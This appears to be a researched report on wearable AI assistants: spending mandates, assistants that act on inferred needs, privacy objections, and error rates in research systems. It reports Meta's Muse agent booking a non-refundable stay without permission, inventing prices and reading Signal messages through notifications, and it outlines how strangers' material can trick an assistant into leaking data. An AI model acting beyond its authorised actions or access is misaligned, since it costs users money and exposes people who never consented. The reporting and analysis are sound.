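With these records, a shop can verify who signed and whether the cart has changed, and a bank has better evidence if the customer later disputes the payment. Neither can verify that the user's words captured what they wanted. Software can easily compare a price with $150, but deciding what counts as "good seats" requires judgement, and the agent making that judgement is the one the mandate is supposed to restrain. The protocol therefore protects users best when their conditions are numbers, dates or names. Visa, Mastercard and American Express are promoting their own schemes, according to Forkast, so a wearer's mandate might not work with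 every card.

### A sample mandate for rides

The mandate below is a hypothetical example for the traveller in New York. It assumes that an American bank offers the kind of limits Lloyds enforced for the pizzas. If a proposed ride meets every condition, the assistant books and pays without asking.

| Condition | Setting | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Company | One named ride company | Bank |
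| Maximum fare | $80 per ride | Bank |
| Maximum total | $400 per month | Bank |
| Expiry | 31 March 2027 | Bank |
| Saved destinations | Home, office, JFK, LaGuardia, sister's flat | Ride company or a program like Sentinel |
| Pickup hours | 5 a.m. to 11 p.m. | Ride company or a program like Sentinel |
| Number of rides | Two per day | Ride company or a program like Sentinel |

The bank can't enforce the whole mandate, because a payment request normally contains an amount and a payee but no destination. The ride company can check the destination and pickup time, and so can any program that checks the assistant's booking request before it goes out. If only the bank enforces its part, the assistant could book a $79 ride to anywhere in the city.

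Without the monthly total, a faulty assistant could book two $80 rides a day and spend $4,800 over 30 days before the mandate stopped it, twelve times what the total allows.

Even if every condition works as intended, some mistakes get through.

| Mistake | Result |
|---|---|
| The fare to JFK has risen to $140 | Stopped by the maximum fare |
| The assistant mishears the destination and picks an unlisted address | Stopped by the saved destinations |
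| A calendar error leads to a booking for 3 a.m. | Stopped by the pickup hours |
| A software fault keeps ordering cars | Stopped after the second ride |
| An $18 ride goes to the sister's flat instead of home | Goes through |
| A $60 ride goes to LaGuardia for a flight from JFK | Goes through |
| The car goes to the wrong hotel entrance | Goes through |
| The assistant orders a second car while the first is on its way | Goes through |

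The mandate is good at stopping unusual rides, but a cheap ride to the wrong saved address looks like an ordinary one. The traveller could add a condition that airport rides must match the flight in the calendar. That would catch the LaGuardia booking if the assistant had misheard the request. But if the assistant chose LaGuardia because the calendar was out of date, the booking would pass the check, which relies on the same wrong entry.

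The cap also limits only the fare. Someone who ends up at LaGuardia by mistake loses $60 on the ride and perhaps several hundred dollars on a missed flight. The traveller might reasonably remove both airports from the list and confirm rides to them individually.

A mandate can easily stop fewer mistakes than a confirmation does. Suppose four out of ten wrong bookings break one of the mandate's conditions. The mandate would stop those four, while a final confirmation with the 76% success rate from the earlier hypothetical case would stop seven or eight. But fares for the six wrong rides that the mandate allows can total at most $480, and its monthly limit would lower that to $400. A confirmation sets no limit on the fares for the two or three wrong rides that the user misses. Which arrangement is better depends on how attentive the user is and how much harm a wrong ride can do beyond its fare.

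The mandate will also exclude rides that the traveller wants, such as a $95 trip home in heavy rain or a third ride on a busy day. It makes sense for the assistant to ask about these rides instead of blocking them. If 17 of the traveller's 20 rides in a month meet the conditions, the traveller gets three requests instead of 20. Each can include a reason, such as a fare $15 above the limit, and people probably pay more attention to requests that are rare and include a reason. But someone who finds even three requests annoying may raise the maximum fare to $200, which would also have allowed the $140 ride.

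Permissions also go out of date. The sister may move, or the traveller may change jobs and leave the old office on the list. An expiry date makes the traveller renew the permissions, which helps if they check the list first.

A mandate also covers only what its owner thought of in advance. If the airline cancels the flight at midnight, the traveller needs a hotel room more than a car, but a mandate for rides doesn't let the assistant book a room.

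## The case for assistants that act on needs they infer

A wearer can approve an action, or permit it in advance, only if they have thought of it. If an airline cancels a flight at midnight, a traveller may be asleep at the gate and miss the message. By the time they wake up and ask for a room, the nearby hotels may be full. An assistant that acts on inferred needs could find the message, work out that the traveller is stranded, and offer a room or book one.

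Supporters of such assistants argue that waiting for instructions can also be risky. For example, an assistant that waits to be asked won't book the wrong hotel, but the traveller may end up without a room.

Inferring needs also makes the best use of a device that senses all day. Someone who knows what they want can take out a phone and ask for it, but a phone in a pocket can't see what its owner has overlooked. *ProactEgoMem* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that keep track of a wearer's surroundings, gives the example of a tap left running while the wearer cooks. A wearer who has forgotten the tap won't ask about it. Amazon's head of devices, Panos Panay, makes a commercial version of this argument in *AI devices that see, listen and record*, Eadicicco's report for CNN. He expects most people to want an assistant that knows about their whole day, because "the more they know, the better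 off they can complete tasks for you".

Some people have difficulty asking for the help they need. A blind wearer can't ask about a warning sign they don't know is there, and someone with a failing memory may forget there was anything to ask.

Other people could ask for help but would prefer not to. Lee, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sensible Agent*, held a workshop with 12 people at Google about when augmented-reality glasses should offer help without being asked. Nine were frustrated at having to repeat the same commands for routines such as catching the same bus and starting the same music. Six mentioned places where talking to a device is awkward. One participant couldn't manage a conversation with an agent when rushing, and another didn't always know what they could ask for.

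The researchers then showed 40 people a series of everyday scenes and collected 960 descriptions of the help they would want. Participants rated 97.6% of their own ideas above the lowest point on a five-point scale of usefulness. This shows that people can think of help they would like in most situations. Because the form asked them for ideas, it doesn't show how often they would welcome an interruption.

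### From sensor data to an interruption

An hour of video at 30 frames a second contains 108,000 images, nearly all irrelevant to the wearer's needs, so the assistant must first reduce its sensor data. It can use low-power sensors, such as those for motion and location, to decide when to run the camera. A vision model then describes selected images in a sentence or two, for example that the wearer is walking near a busy street and looking at a bus stop. Software adds any transcribed speech, recent notifications and notes about the wearer's habits to this description.

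From this description, a language model predicts whether the wearer wants help. This differs from interpreting a command because the wearer hasn't said anything and may not have a request in mind. If the model predicts a need, it chooses an action, such as checking the bus timetable or booking a car. It also chooses how to interrupt, or whether to stay silent because the wearer is in a conversation.

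The assistant can use the same inference to make an unprompted offer or take an unprompted action. If it makes an offer, it asks the stranded traveller through the glasses whether to book a room for $160, and waits for an answer before doing anything. If it takes the action, it books the room and tells the traveller afterwards. The offer would only briefly distract a traveller who has already arranged to sleep on a friend's sofa, whereas the booking could cost them $160.

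### Sensible Agent: offers the wearer can answer with a nod

Sensible Agent, the prototype that Lee and colleagues built for an Android headset, only makes offers. When the wearer pauses or looks steadily at something, it captures one image. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, describes the place and activity, and a sound classifier estimates how noisy the place is. The researchers supplied some facts by hand, including whether the wearer was in a hurry.

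The model then chooses a suggestion and how to present it, guided by six worked examples from the earlier survey. It can show several options if more than one kind of help might be useful, ask a yes-or-no question if it has one good guess, or display a small icon if the guess is very likely to be right and the stakes are low. In one example, a shopper is hurrying through a familiar supermarket. The assistant offers aloud to read out the shopping list, because the shopper is looking from shelf to shelf and could miss a message on the display. A visitor looking at a painting in a crowded museum gets a silent icon instead.

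The software also selects how the wearer can answer. It turns off voice input in noisy places and lets a cook with busy hands nod. Someone with a free hand can hold a thumbs-up for a second. Such gestures may be too casual for approving a purchase, but in this prototype accepting does little more than prompt a language model to compose an answer, which the headset reads aloud.

Ten Google employees tried Sensible Agent and an ordinary voice assistant in scenes such as reading a menu, riding a bus and cooking. They rated the mental demand of Sensible Agent at 21.1 out of 100, against 65.0 for the voice assistant, and gave it an average preference score of 6.0 out of 7, against 3.8. Sensible Agent took longer, averaging 28.5 seconds per interaction against 16.4. Du and Lee (2025) argue in *Sensible Agent*, Google's shorter account of the work, that participants found the delay acceptable, given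 their strong preference for the system. The real difference in time may be smaller, because participants tapped the headset when they were ready to begin, so the timing may have left out the seconds they spent working out what to ask.

These results support the claim that making a request takes effort, but they don't show that an assistant can tell when to step in. The experimenter triggered each suggestion in a scene written to call for one, so the assistant never interrupted participants for no reason. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested no high-stakes tasks.

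### ContextAgent: from a score to a booking

*ContextAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that can act without asking the wearer. It converts video and sound from glasses and earphones into text, then combines this with phone notifications and a description of the wearer. A language model writes out its reasoning and scores the need for help from 1 to 5. If the score is 3 or higher, the system automatically runs the tools the model has planned, one after another; otherwise it stays silent.

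Fourteen of its 20 tools only look things up, such as the weather or the price of a product. The other six can book an Uber, send an email, add an event to the calendar, arrange a meeting, set a timer or play music. The Uber tool takes a starting point and a destination and returns a booking confirmation, with no field for a maximum fare. The system's prompt includes an instruction to propose help only when the model fully understands what the user is doing, but no other software enforces it.

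To test the system, the researchers built a benchmark of 1,000 situations from nine areas of daily life. People wrote 200 initial examples, and language models generated more for annotators to check. The table compares ContextAgent, running on a small model trained for the task, with GPT-4o, a larger model given ten examples in its prompt.

| Result | ContextAgent on Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o with examples |
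|---|---|---|
| Judged the need for help correctly | 89.4% | 92.1% |
| Stepped in when nobody needed help | 9.1% | 2.0% |
| Missed a need | 1.3% | 5.7% |
| Gave the tools entirely correct details | 45.9% | 59.6% |

ContextAgent rarely missed a need, but it stepped in when there was none more than four times as often as GPT-4o, which missed more needs. Neither reliably got details right, such as a destination or the text of an email. If ContextAgent got an address wrong, it would book the ride without giving the wearer a chance to reject it.

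All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably fill in the details better. It is less clear that they would be better at inferring what a wearer wants, because the benchmark measures agreement with annotators about written situations. A version of ContextAgent built on a Llama model was also less accurate when it had to interpret real recordings. It judged the need correctly in 87.4% of the written situations and 83.0% of a smaller set with video and sound.

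### ProAgent: staying silent for most of the day

A benchmark made of separate situations leaves out the long stretches of a day when the wearer needs nothing. *ProAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a system for display glasses from Rokid and RayNeo. The system takes an image once a minute by default, and every five seconds when the wearer is moving or near somewhere useful, such as a shop or station. It slows down again if the model detects no need for help.

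ProAgent has two filters for its suggestions. One blocks a suggestion when successive images differ too much, since a wearer who is interested in a pair of headphones, for example, keeps looking at them. The other blocks suggestions that repeat a recent one. When the researchers removed these filters, the number of suggestions nearly doubled, with almost no change in the system's overall score for detecting needs.

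Twenty people recorded 92 hours of daily life in five cities, then marked in their own video when they would have wanted help and what kind. This is a better test than ContextAgent's because the wearers decided what counted as a need. ProAgent was up to 27.7% more accurate than competing designs and had up to 20.5% fewer false detections.

The recordings also show that help can quickly lose its value. Participants marked the period in which each piece of help would be acceptable, and these periods averaged 2.8 minutes. For example, a train's arrival time can help someone approaching a station decide whether to hurry, but not once the train has gone. ProAgent took an average of 4.5 seconds to decide, so it could usually help in time.

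ProAgent uses the same kinds of tools as ContextAgent, but the help that Yang and colleagues describe is almost all information, such as train times, discounts and the calories in a snack. Participants preferred this to being asked whether they needed help. "Would you like the train times?" interrupts the wearer and needs an answer, while "Your train leaves in three minutes" is useful even if the wearer doesn't reply. An assistant therefore has more options than offering to help or doing the whole task. It can often do the harmless part without asking, such as looking up prices, and leave the purchase to the wearer.

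Several successors from 2026 also concentrate on guidance, timing and memory. *Pro²Assist* helps wearers of smart glasses through long tasks step by step. *Vinci2* draws on a longer record of what the camera has seen, and *EgoVoice* deals with whether and when an assistant should speak, and what it should say. *ProactEgoMem* distinguishes notifying the wearer from intervening on their behalf, but its interventions consist of storing memories, such as where the wearer put a tool. These projects may make unprompted offers much better, but they don't show that assistants are ready to book or buy.

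### When the assistant is wrong about the person

An assistant can understand a situation correctly and still misjudge the person in it. Eadicicco spent several months testing wearables for CNN, including Amazon's Bee, a wristband that records conversations and offers advice. At a board game night, she mentioned that she was moving to a new apartment in the autumn. Bee later reminded her to book movers for October, which she found useful. It also wrongly inferred that the move was making her anxious about "stability" and her "sense of home", and suggested that she photograph a favourite corner of her current apartment.

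Both suggestions came from the same remark, but the reminder relied on something she had said, while the comment about anxiety relied on a guess about her feelings. An assistant can check a moving date against a calendar, but it has no similar record of a mood, and the wearer's denial may be the only evidence that it was wrong.

Amazon replied that Bee's insights can be less precise early on, when it has little context, and that users can mark some of them as inaccurate. Learning from corrections seems to help with preferences. Some of ProAgent's false detections came from comparing prices for cheap goods when the wearer cared only about expensive ones, or announcing buses at a stop the wearer rarely used. Once ProAgent could learn from spoken feedback, false detections fell by 5.8%. This modest gain came from correcting errors that are easy to describe, unlike a mistaken inference about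 someone's feelings.

An assistant can also learn the wrong lesson from corrections. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey of the field, warns against treating every dismissal as a permanent preference. A wearer who dismisses the bus times on Monday may need them on Friday, when the car won't start. If the assistant has learned not to offer them at that stop, the wearer won't see a mistake to correct.

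Amazon's reply works best for an assistant that only makes suggestions. Eadicicco could dismiss the comment about anxiety because Bee showed it to her. If the wristband had instead messaged a friend that she was struggling with the move, she would have had to explain herself, and the friend might not have believed her. An assistant could also act on a false inference without revealing it, for example by paying extra for a flexible ticket because it judged the traveller to be nervous. The traveller would see the higher fare but not the inference behind it, and so couldn't mark that inference as inaccurate.

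### Whether wearers want offers or actions

In ProAgent's user study of unprompted help, 85% of participants were satisfied and willing to use the system in daily life. Three-quarters found its help useful, and three-quarters said it wasn't intrusive, with the rest neutral on intrusiveness. But they were rating help that the system had generated from recorded situations, and a suggestion that looks reasonable afterwards may be irritating in the middle of a conversation. Also, 90% of the participants had no earlier experience with this kind of assistant to compare it with.

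The participants were also the same 20 people who had made the recordings. They all came from universities, and their average age was 24. Ten Google employees tested Sensible Agent. Tests on these two groups provide little evidence about older or disabled wearers, who may benefit most.

Even frequent acceptance in daily life wouldn't prove that the help was good, because a wearer might nod at every suggestion just to make it go away. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* recommends studying whether people can notice, correct, cancel and recover from mistaken help while they carry on with what they were doing.

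There is much less evidence that wearers would accept unprompted actions. Only four of the 12 people in Google's workshop wanted the assistant to control things automatically, and their examples were modest, such as turning off the lights or muting calls while driving. In a YouGov survey, 13% of British adults said they were likely to let AI make a payment for them in the next year, but they might well be less willing if they hadn't asked for the purchase. None of the studies of Sensible Agent, ContextAgent or ProAgent tested how people react when an assistant spends their money unasked.

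The case for unprompted action therefore rests mainly on situations where waiting for an answer would defeat the purpose. Some watches already call the emergency services after a hard fall, when the wearer may be unable to respond. For the traveller asleep at the gate, an assistant could reserve a room that can be cancelled free of charge, then ask about it when they wake up, in case the inference was wrong. A non-refundable room would be much harder to justify. *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes acting on uncertain intent among the risks of giving such assistants more initiative.

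Making the assistant ask first would prevent many of these mistakes, but it would still need just as much information. To offer a room at midnight, it must already have access to the traveller's messages and location. More personal information also improves its guesses. When Yang and colleagues removed the descriptions of the wearer from ContextAgent, its accuracy in judging needs fell from 87.4% to 80.6%.

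## The case for withholding access from such assistants

An assistant that books a hotel room for a stranded traveller needs a browser and a way to pay, as well as access to the traveller's messages and location. A map app can have the location and a shop can store the card details without much danger. Critics object to one assistant having all of these at once, particularly if it also watches people all day and listens to them without their agreement.

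Meredith Whittaker, president of the encrypted messaging service Signal, argued in a speech that an agent needs access to the user's calendar, credit card, browser, contacts and messages to book a restaurant for a group of friends (Observer, *Signal Chief Meredith Whittaker Sounds Alarm On Agentic A.I.’s Privacy Threat*, 2025). At a later debate, she accepted that such an agent is convenient but objected that it also has to take several steps without explicit consent and is open to prompt injection (Open to Debate, *Transcript*).

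### How separation limits the damage

Phones normally keep apps apart, so a fault in a ride app doesn't expose the owner's messages. An assistant with access to both can carry information from one to the other. Suppose it can read five kinds of private information (messages, calendar, contacts, location and camera images) and send information out in four ways (email, texts, web forms and social media posts). Each of the five kinds could leak in any of the four ways, which makes 20 possible leaks. Connecting a sixth source adds four more, although the wearer probably thinks of it as connecting one app.

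An assistant can leak private information by mistake. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) warn in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that an agent with access to phone conversations and social media could publish intimate details without the consent of the people involved. An agent connected to a bank account could empty it.

A stranger can trick an AI assistant into handing over private data if the assistant can read that data, take in material from strangers and send information out. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta", according to Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy*. Glasses that watch all day can't avoid strangers' material, because it includes posters and overheard conversations. Their maker therefore has to limit what the assistant knows or what it can send. This is the best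 reason to be stricter about an always-sensing assistant than about one that works only with typed requests.

### What the critics would forbid

Signal wants Apple, Google and Microsoft to give apps a documented way to keep AI out of their screens, files, notifications and programming interfaces without damaging the apps' main functions, according to Help Net Security's *Signal blocks AI assistants from peeking at your private messages* (2026). Whittaker also wants AI companies to respect that choice and operating systems to enforce it. Signal isn't asking for a ban on agents. An agent could still book the restaurant and text the friends through an app that allows it access, but it would have to stay out of Signal.

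Whittaker also wants companies to open their agents to outside safety researchers. For military operations and government infrastructure, she wants some components to be formally verified, meaning mathematically proven to behave as specified.

Signal's proposal would give app makers some power over their users. A blind person might want their glasses to read Signal messages aloud and send the replies. Signal doesn't prevent this today, because users can switch off its current protections, but a general opt-out for developers might not include such a switch.

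In a paper written at the AI company Hugging Face, Mitchell and colleagues oppose a particular kind of software. They sort AI systems into five levels by how much the model controls. The last column of the table applies these levels to a ride.

| Level | What the model controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Rewords a fare notice for the glasses to read aloud |
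| Router | Which of several fixed paths the program takes | Sends the request to the ride service or the map |
| Tool call | Which function runs, and with what values | Requests a ride to JFK |
| Multi-step agent | Which step comes next, and when to stop | Compares two companies, then books one |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | Writes its own program to operate a ride company's website |

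The paper proposes forbidding only the last level, which it defines as systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. It would allow semi-autonomous systems that people still partly control. An assistant that books rides through a fixed set of functions is at the third or fourth level, so the proposal would allow it.

Some research systems come closer to writing code that goes beyond predefined constraints. *VisionClaw* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) connected Meta's glasses to an open-source agent that frequently runs commands on a computer. A model that composes such commands is writing code, and whether it goes beyond those constraints depends on how its owner has set it up.

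Mitchell and colleagues also argue that risk grows with each level of control the user gives up. They base this on a review of products and earlier research, not on measurements of how often agents at each level cause harm. The trend is plausible, but a wearer can't tell from it whether the added risk of letting an assistant book a car is large or trivial.

### What Reuters found about Muse

In February 2025, Mitchell and colleagues wrote that technology companies had held back agents that make purchases autonomously. But on 18 November 2026, Reuters published an investigation of Meta's AI agent, Muse, that included an unauthorised purchase. The report, which The Straits Times ran as *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*, drew on more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees described unwanted behaviour since the September launch.

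According to one post, Muse booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. Other employees wrote that it had invented prices for things they bought, which cost them money. Some received messages about childcare requests they hadn't made or products they hadn't ordered. The man who received the random bank balances mentioned earlier was using Muse for fishing weather and tides and had never discussed banking with it. Another employee got an offer to contact a seller about collecting a coffee table and described the exchange as "not my conversation", according to UA.News' *Meta employees reported possible access by Muse AI agent to Signal chats*.

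One of the posts led Reuters to run its own tests. Muse had reminded an employee to answer her sister's message on Signal, an app she was sure she hadn't given it access to. A colleague replied that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones.

Reuters tested this explanation with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society. Signal encrypts messages in transit, but the receiving phone has to decrypt them for display, and Android may show the text in a notification. When the testers asked Muse to read Signal messages on an Android phone, it took them from the notifications and didn't use Connector, Meta's tool for linking apps. On a Mac, Muse combined screenshots with accessibility tools Apple built for disabled people. An iPhone blocked the same requests.

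The testers confirmed that Muse had access to the messages, but because they asked for the messages, they didn't reproduce the unprompted reminder. Glasses that read incoming messages aloud commonly need a similar permission. A wearer may grant it to hear a text while walking, without expecting an agent to use the text for something else.

AI Now helped investigate what Muse could reach, while the call for new rules came from Whittaker. Whittaker co-founded AI Now and is its chief adviser, according to Tiền Phong's *Chatbot AI không phải là bạn của bạn*, so the two aren't independent critics.

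Meta's spokesperson, Daniel Roberts, called the cases "isolated incidents". He said many of the apparent mix-ups between accounts were hallucinations, information the model had made up, and that Meta had already dealt with them. Meta also said that employees test versions of Muse that the public doesn't have, UA.News reports.

Hallucination is a reasonable explanation for the bank balances, and Reuters couldn't establish whether they were real. It doesn't explain the Signal messages, which Muse retrieved in tests outside Meta, or the Airbnb booking. An invented detail can also do harm once an agent acts on it, as it did to the employees who paid more than they expected.

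It is harder to judge whether the incidents are isolated. People have downloaded Muse more than 10 million times, and many of the two dozen complaints came from a group where employees go to report problems, so they show what can go wrong but not how often it does.

### Companies that already limit access

Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* that Amazon blocked Muse from its shop on 20 September. Amazon had first asked Meta to keep Muse away, and Meta refused, according to TechCentral.ie's *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent*. Muse therefore cannot buy a product on Amazon for a person who holds it up to their glasses and asks, whatever permission they have given.

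Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself as an agent and could see customers' account pages and purchase histories. SC Media's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its marketplace* quotes Amazon's description of Muse as an "undisclosed third party moving through customer accounts." Hiding passwords from Muse doesn't prevent this access, since a logged-in agent can still read past orders. Amazon's concern about undisclosed agents may be sincere, but the block is weak evidence that Muse is dangerous, because Amazon develops its own AI agents and has a commercial reason to keep Muse out.

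Two days after the Reuters report, Signal began to block screenshots by default on iPhones, and on Android phones when it detects an AI assistant trying to read the screen. The Korea Times' *Signal restricts screenshots to block AI agents from reading messages* (2026) reports that Whittaker called the protections incomplete. They don't stop agents such as Muse from reading notifications, according to Engadget's *Signal now blocks screenshots by default to stymie AI agents*, so they wouldn't have prevented the access that Reuters found on Android. Users can hide message text from their notifications, but glasses that depend on notifications then couldn't read the messages aloud.

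Apple and Google told Reuters that they were considering changes to give people more control over what they authorise agents to do. Apple had already released one such change on 16 November, in a test version of its Mac software that separates accessibility access from broader control of the computer. Permissions that users granted earlier remain in effect, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta's Muse AI Accessed Signal Messages in Tests*. The change therefore helps people who install an agent now more than those who had already set up Muse.

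### People who never agreed

A final confirmation, a mandate and an unprompted offer all leave the decision to the wearer, without involving anyone else the action affects. The Meta employee's sister had written to her on an encrypted service and had no say in whether Muse read the message. The sister's own settings couldn't have prevented it, because the agent was on someone else's phone.

Freedom of the Press Foundation's *chatgpt gets all up in your imessages* points out that this problem is older than AI, since anyone in a chat could always take a screenshot and store it elsewhere. But a friend who takes a screenshot chooses to copy one message, whereas an agent with access to the friend's notifications can read every message that appears there without the friend choosing to share it.

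Bystanders have even less control, because they haven't chosen to communicate with the wearer at all. In their discussion of *VisionClaw*, Liu and colleagues argue that people who notice ordinary camera glasses may worry about being filmed, but when the camera is connected to an agent, the worry becomes "that person's AI might be identifying and searching me."

A recording usually harms a bystander only if someone later watches or shares it, but an agent could read a name badge at a conference, look up the person's employer and message a colleague about them while the conversation is still going on. The bystander wouldn't see a confirmation request and would have no permission to withdraw. If the agent confused them with someone of the same name, they might never learn why the colleague avoided them.

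Liu and colleagues raise the argument as a possibility that needs its own study. They tried the system themselves in daily life and didn't survey the people around them. But one of their examples supports the concern. Partway through a casual conversation, a wearer decided it was worth keeping and told the assistant to save it, which worked because the microphone had been on from the start. The other speaker couldn't have objected to the recording at the beginning, when even the wearer had no plan to keep it.

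Existing safeguards are incomplete. Google removes bystanders' faces from camera images, which makes it harder to identify a stranger by sight, but a name badge or an overheard introduction could still reveal who they are. Liu and colleagues suggest that people may get used to audio-only assistants first, and leave open whether these would be more acceptable.

In a related case, Ireland's data protection regulator got X, Elon Musk's social network, to stop training AI on information about third parties that its agent had collected, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агент Meta Muse без ведома пользователей читал их сообщения в Signal*. One example was a holiday photo sent to a friend who had connected the agent. The decision concerned training, so it doesn't settle whether an agent may act on such a photo.

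### How well the defenders' answers work

Defenders reply that withholding access hurts the people who have most to gain from it. Even Mitchell and colleagues list helping a blind user navigate busy staircases among the possible benefits of agents. Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute and debated Whittaker, argues that before AI agents, only wealthy people could delegate such tasks. He used Muse to block five large data brokers, which trade in personal information, from using his details, and says it took a six-word prompt.

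This is a good argument against a general ban, but a weaker one for giving one assistant access to everything. An assistant needs a camera to help someone on a staircase, but it doesn't need their bank account, and it can book a ride for a blind wearer without reading their private messages. But an assistant that can't read the wearer's email has to ask more questions, and answering them would be especially hard for a wearer who finds speaking difficult. Bystanders also get no say, however much the wearer benefits.

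Meta's answer is containment, through Sentinel and a separate virtual machine for each user. SC Media reports that it is also working on a more private machine called Muse Confidential VM. If the separation works, it should prevent the mixing of accounts that employees feared, but it does much less to protect information that the user's own agent collects. Muse got the Signal messages through permissions on the phone and the Mac, and a secure machine in the cloud doesn't narrow those permissions. Signal also objects that confidential computing, which protects data while a computer processes it, would still let AI providers decide how much privacy users get, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Signal Moves to Block iOS and Android AI Agents From Reading Chats*.

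Finally, users may not know what they have allowed, even though Meta and Google both say that users grant these permissions explicitly and deliberately. The employee with the Signal reminder didn't know. She had granted one permission that covered notifications from many apps, and nothing about it indicated that Muse would read her sister's messages. Users who know what they have allowed can usually limit future access by withdrawing permission. In her case, that would stop Muse from reading the next message but wouldn't undo anything Muse had already done with the last one.

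A better permission would let an agent read only specified apps. The iPhone tests suggest that an operating system can enforce this limit, since the same agent made the same requests there and got nothing. This would address much of Signal's objection for people who use its app. It would not help the stranger at the conference, because there is no app on the wearer's phone that could be excluded to protect them.

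## How often wearable assistants get a request wrong

The right level of checking depends partly on how often the assistant makes mistakes. Confirming every action would mostly waste the wearer's time if the assistant got one request in a thousand wrong, but if it got one in ten wrong, few people would let it book cars under a standing permission, and fewer still on a guess. Google publishes no error rate for its assistant, and Rokid announced its ride service without reporting a trial, so most of the evidence comes from research systems.

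VisionClaw is the most useful of these systems for judging how often requests go wrong, because Liu and colleagues tested it on whole tasks, from the spoken request to the finished action. They published the results in April 2026.

### How VisionClaw works

VisionClaw has three layers, which sense, interpret and act. The sensing layer uses Meta's Ray-Ban glasses, which send sound and video to an app on the wearer's phone. The camera supplies 24 frames a second, but the app forwards only about one frame a second, compressed to save bandwidth and fees.

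The sound and images go to Gemini Live, Google's service for spoken conversation with an AI model. Gemini can answer simple questions itself. If the wearer wants something done, such as adding eggs to a shopping list, Gemini writes a short description of the task and passes it to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a separate computer. OpenClaw carries out the task in a browser, an email account or another program, and Gemini gives the wearer the result.

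If Gemini misreads a total of $18 as $13, OpenClaw saves the wrong figure without making any error of its own.

### The laboratory comparison

Liu and colleagues asked 12 people, with an average age of about 28, to do each of four tasks in three ways. With VisionClaw, they could look at an object and ask it to do the whole task. With OpenClaw on a phone, they had to type or dictate the details because the agent could act but had no camera view. In the third, the glasses answered questions about what was in the camera's view, and participants finished the task by hand.

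The table shows how many of the 12 succeeded at each task.

| Task | VisionClaw | Agent on a phone | Finished by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save a note of a receipt's shop, items and total | 7 | 12 | 12 |
| Draft an email to the first author of a printed paper | 10 | 8 | 12 |
| Check a book's rating and add it to a cart if above 4.5 | 12 | 11 | 11 |
| Control a smart light bulb | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| All 48 attempts | 41 (85.4%) | 43 (89.6%) | 47 (97.9%) |

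The researchers ignored small typing errors but counted a task as failed if essential information was missing or wrong, or if the result was too garbled to use. By this standard, VisionClaw succeeded on only 58% of receipts. It took an average of 102 seconds per receipt, compared with 149 by hand, but saving 47 seconds isn't worthwhile if the note is wrong five times in 12.

The overall difference in success was not statistically significant. By the researchers' test, differences this large would appear about 27% of the time even if all three methods were equally reliable. But a study of 12 people can easily miss a real difference. On the receipt task, five people failed with VisionClaw and succeeded with both other methods, while nobody did the reverse. Even this was not significant after the researchers corrected for making several comparisons. At least seven of the 12 would have had to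 fail this way for the difference to be significant.

The success rates are also imprecise. If the 48 attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the overall rate, based on 41 successes, would be about 73% to 93%. For the receipts alone, it would be about 32% to 81%. The overall interval should perhaps be wider, because each person made four attempts and someone who struggles with one task may struggle with another.

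The VisionClaw study was small, so it is more useful for showing which kinds of task go wrong than how often. All seven of VisionClaw's failures came from the two tasks that involved copying information from paper, and it succeeded in every attempt with the book and the light bulb. Participants only filled a cart and drafted an email, and no task involved spending money or sending a message. The results are therefore little evidence of how often such a system would book the wrong ride.

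Participants also seemed unaware of the difference in reliability. Asked how confident they were that the system had completed the task correctly, they rated VisionClaw 5.08 out of 7 on average, the same as the method they finished by hand. They rated each method as a whole, so this doesn't show that the people with wrong receipts trusted those receipts. One participant, however, said that "you will always have to double check".

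### Everyday use by four of the authors

Four of VisionClaw's authors also wore the system in their daily lives in February and March 2026. They made 555 spoken requests over 25.8 hours of use, about ten a day on the days they used it. They used it to buy groceries, sort email while brushing their teeth, and look up people they were about to meet.

The median response took 12.2 seconds. Requests that needed a browser took 15.5 seconds, and those that needed no tools took 8.4. The authors found the wait less stressful than watching a loading symbol on a phone because they could carry on with what they were doing, but they often couldn't tell whether the agent was still working or had silently failed, because of a lost connection, for example. A traveller who asks for a car and hears nothing for 12 seconds might not know whether the request went through, and repeating it could book a second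 car.

The agent did not respond to 2% of the requests, about 11 in all. The failure rate may be higher, because an agent can respond and still do the wrong thing. Liu and colleagues give no success rate for everyday use, but they report that they were comfortable delegating low-stakes tasks and did not trust the system to make purchases or email important contacts without an on-screen check. One user compared giving it a command to a "lottery".

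These four people knew exactly how VisionClaw worked, had an interest in its success, and could probably work around faults that would defeat an ordinary buyer. Their reluctance to let it make purchases is therefore stronger evidence than a stranger's would be. But VisionClaw is a research prototype built on a Gemini model from 2025, and a finished product with a newer model should fail less often.

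### Hearing the request

Speech recognition is harder on glasses than on a phone held to the mouth, because the wearer may be walking in the wind and other people may be talking nearby. Researchers usually measure its accuracy by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words spoken. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* describes a system for recognising conversation among bystanders that had a word error rate of 13.25% on simulated glasses recordings, compared with 14.14% for an alternative.

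In real recordings, error rates depend heavily on the number of speakers. *The SLT 2026 SmartGlasses Challenge* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest using 106 hours of Mandarin speech recorded on glasses with four microphones. Teams had to transcribe the speech and assign it to the right speaker. The best system had a character error rate of 5.23% for conversations between two people and 27.95% for meetings of three to eight. Every other team that entered the meeting test had an error rate above 48%.

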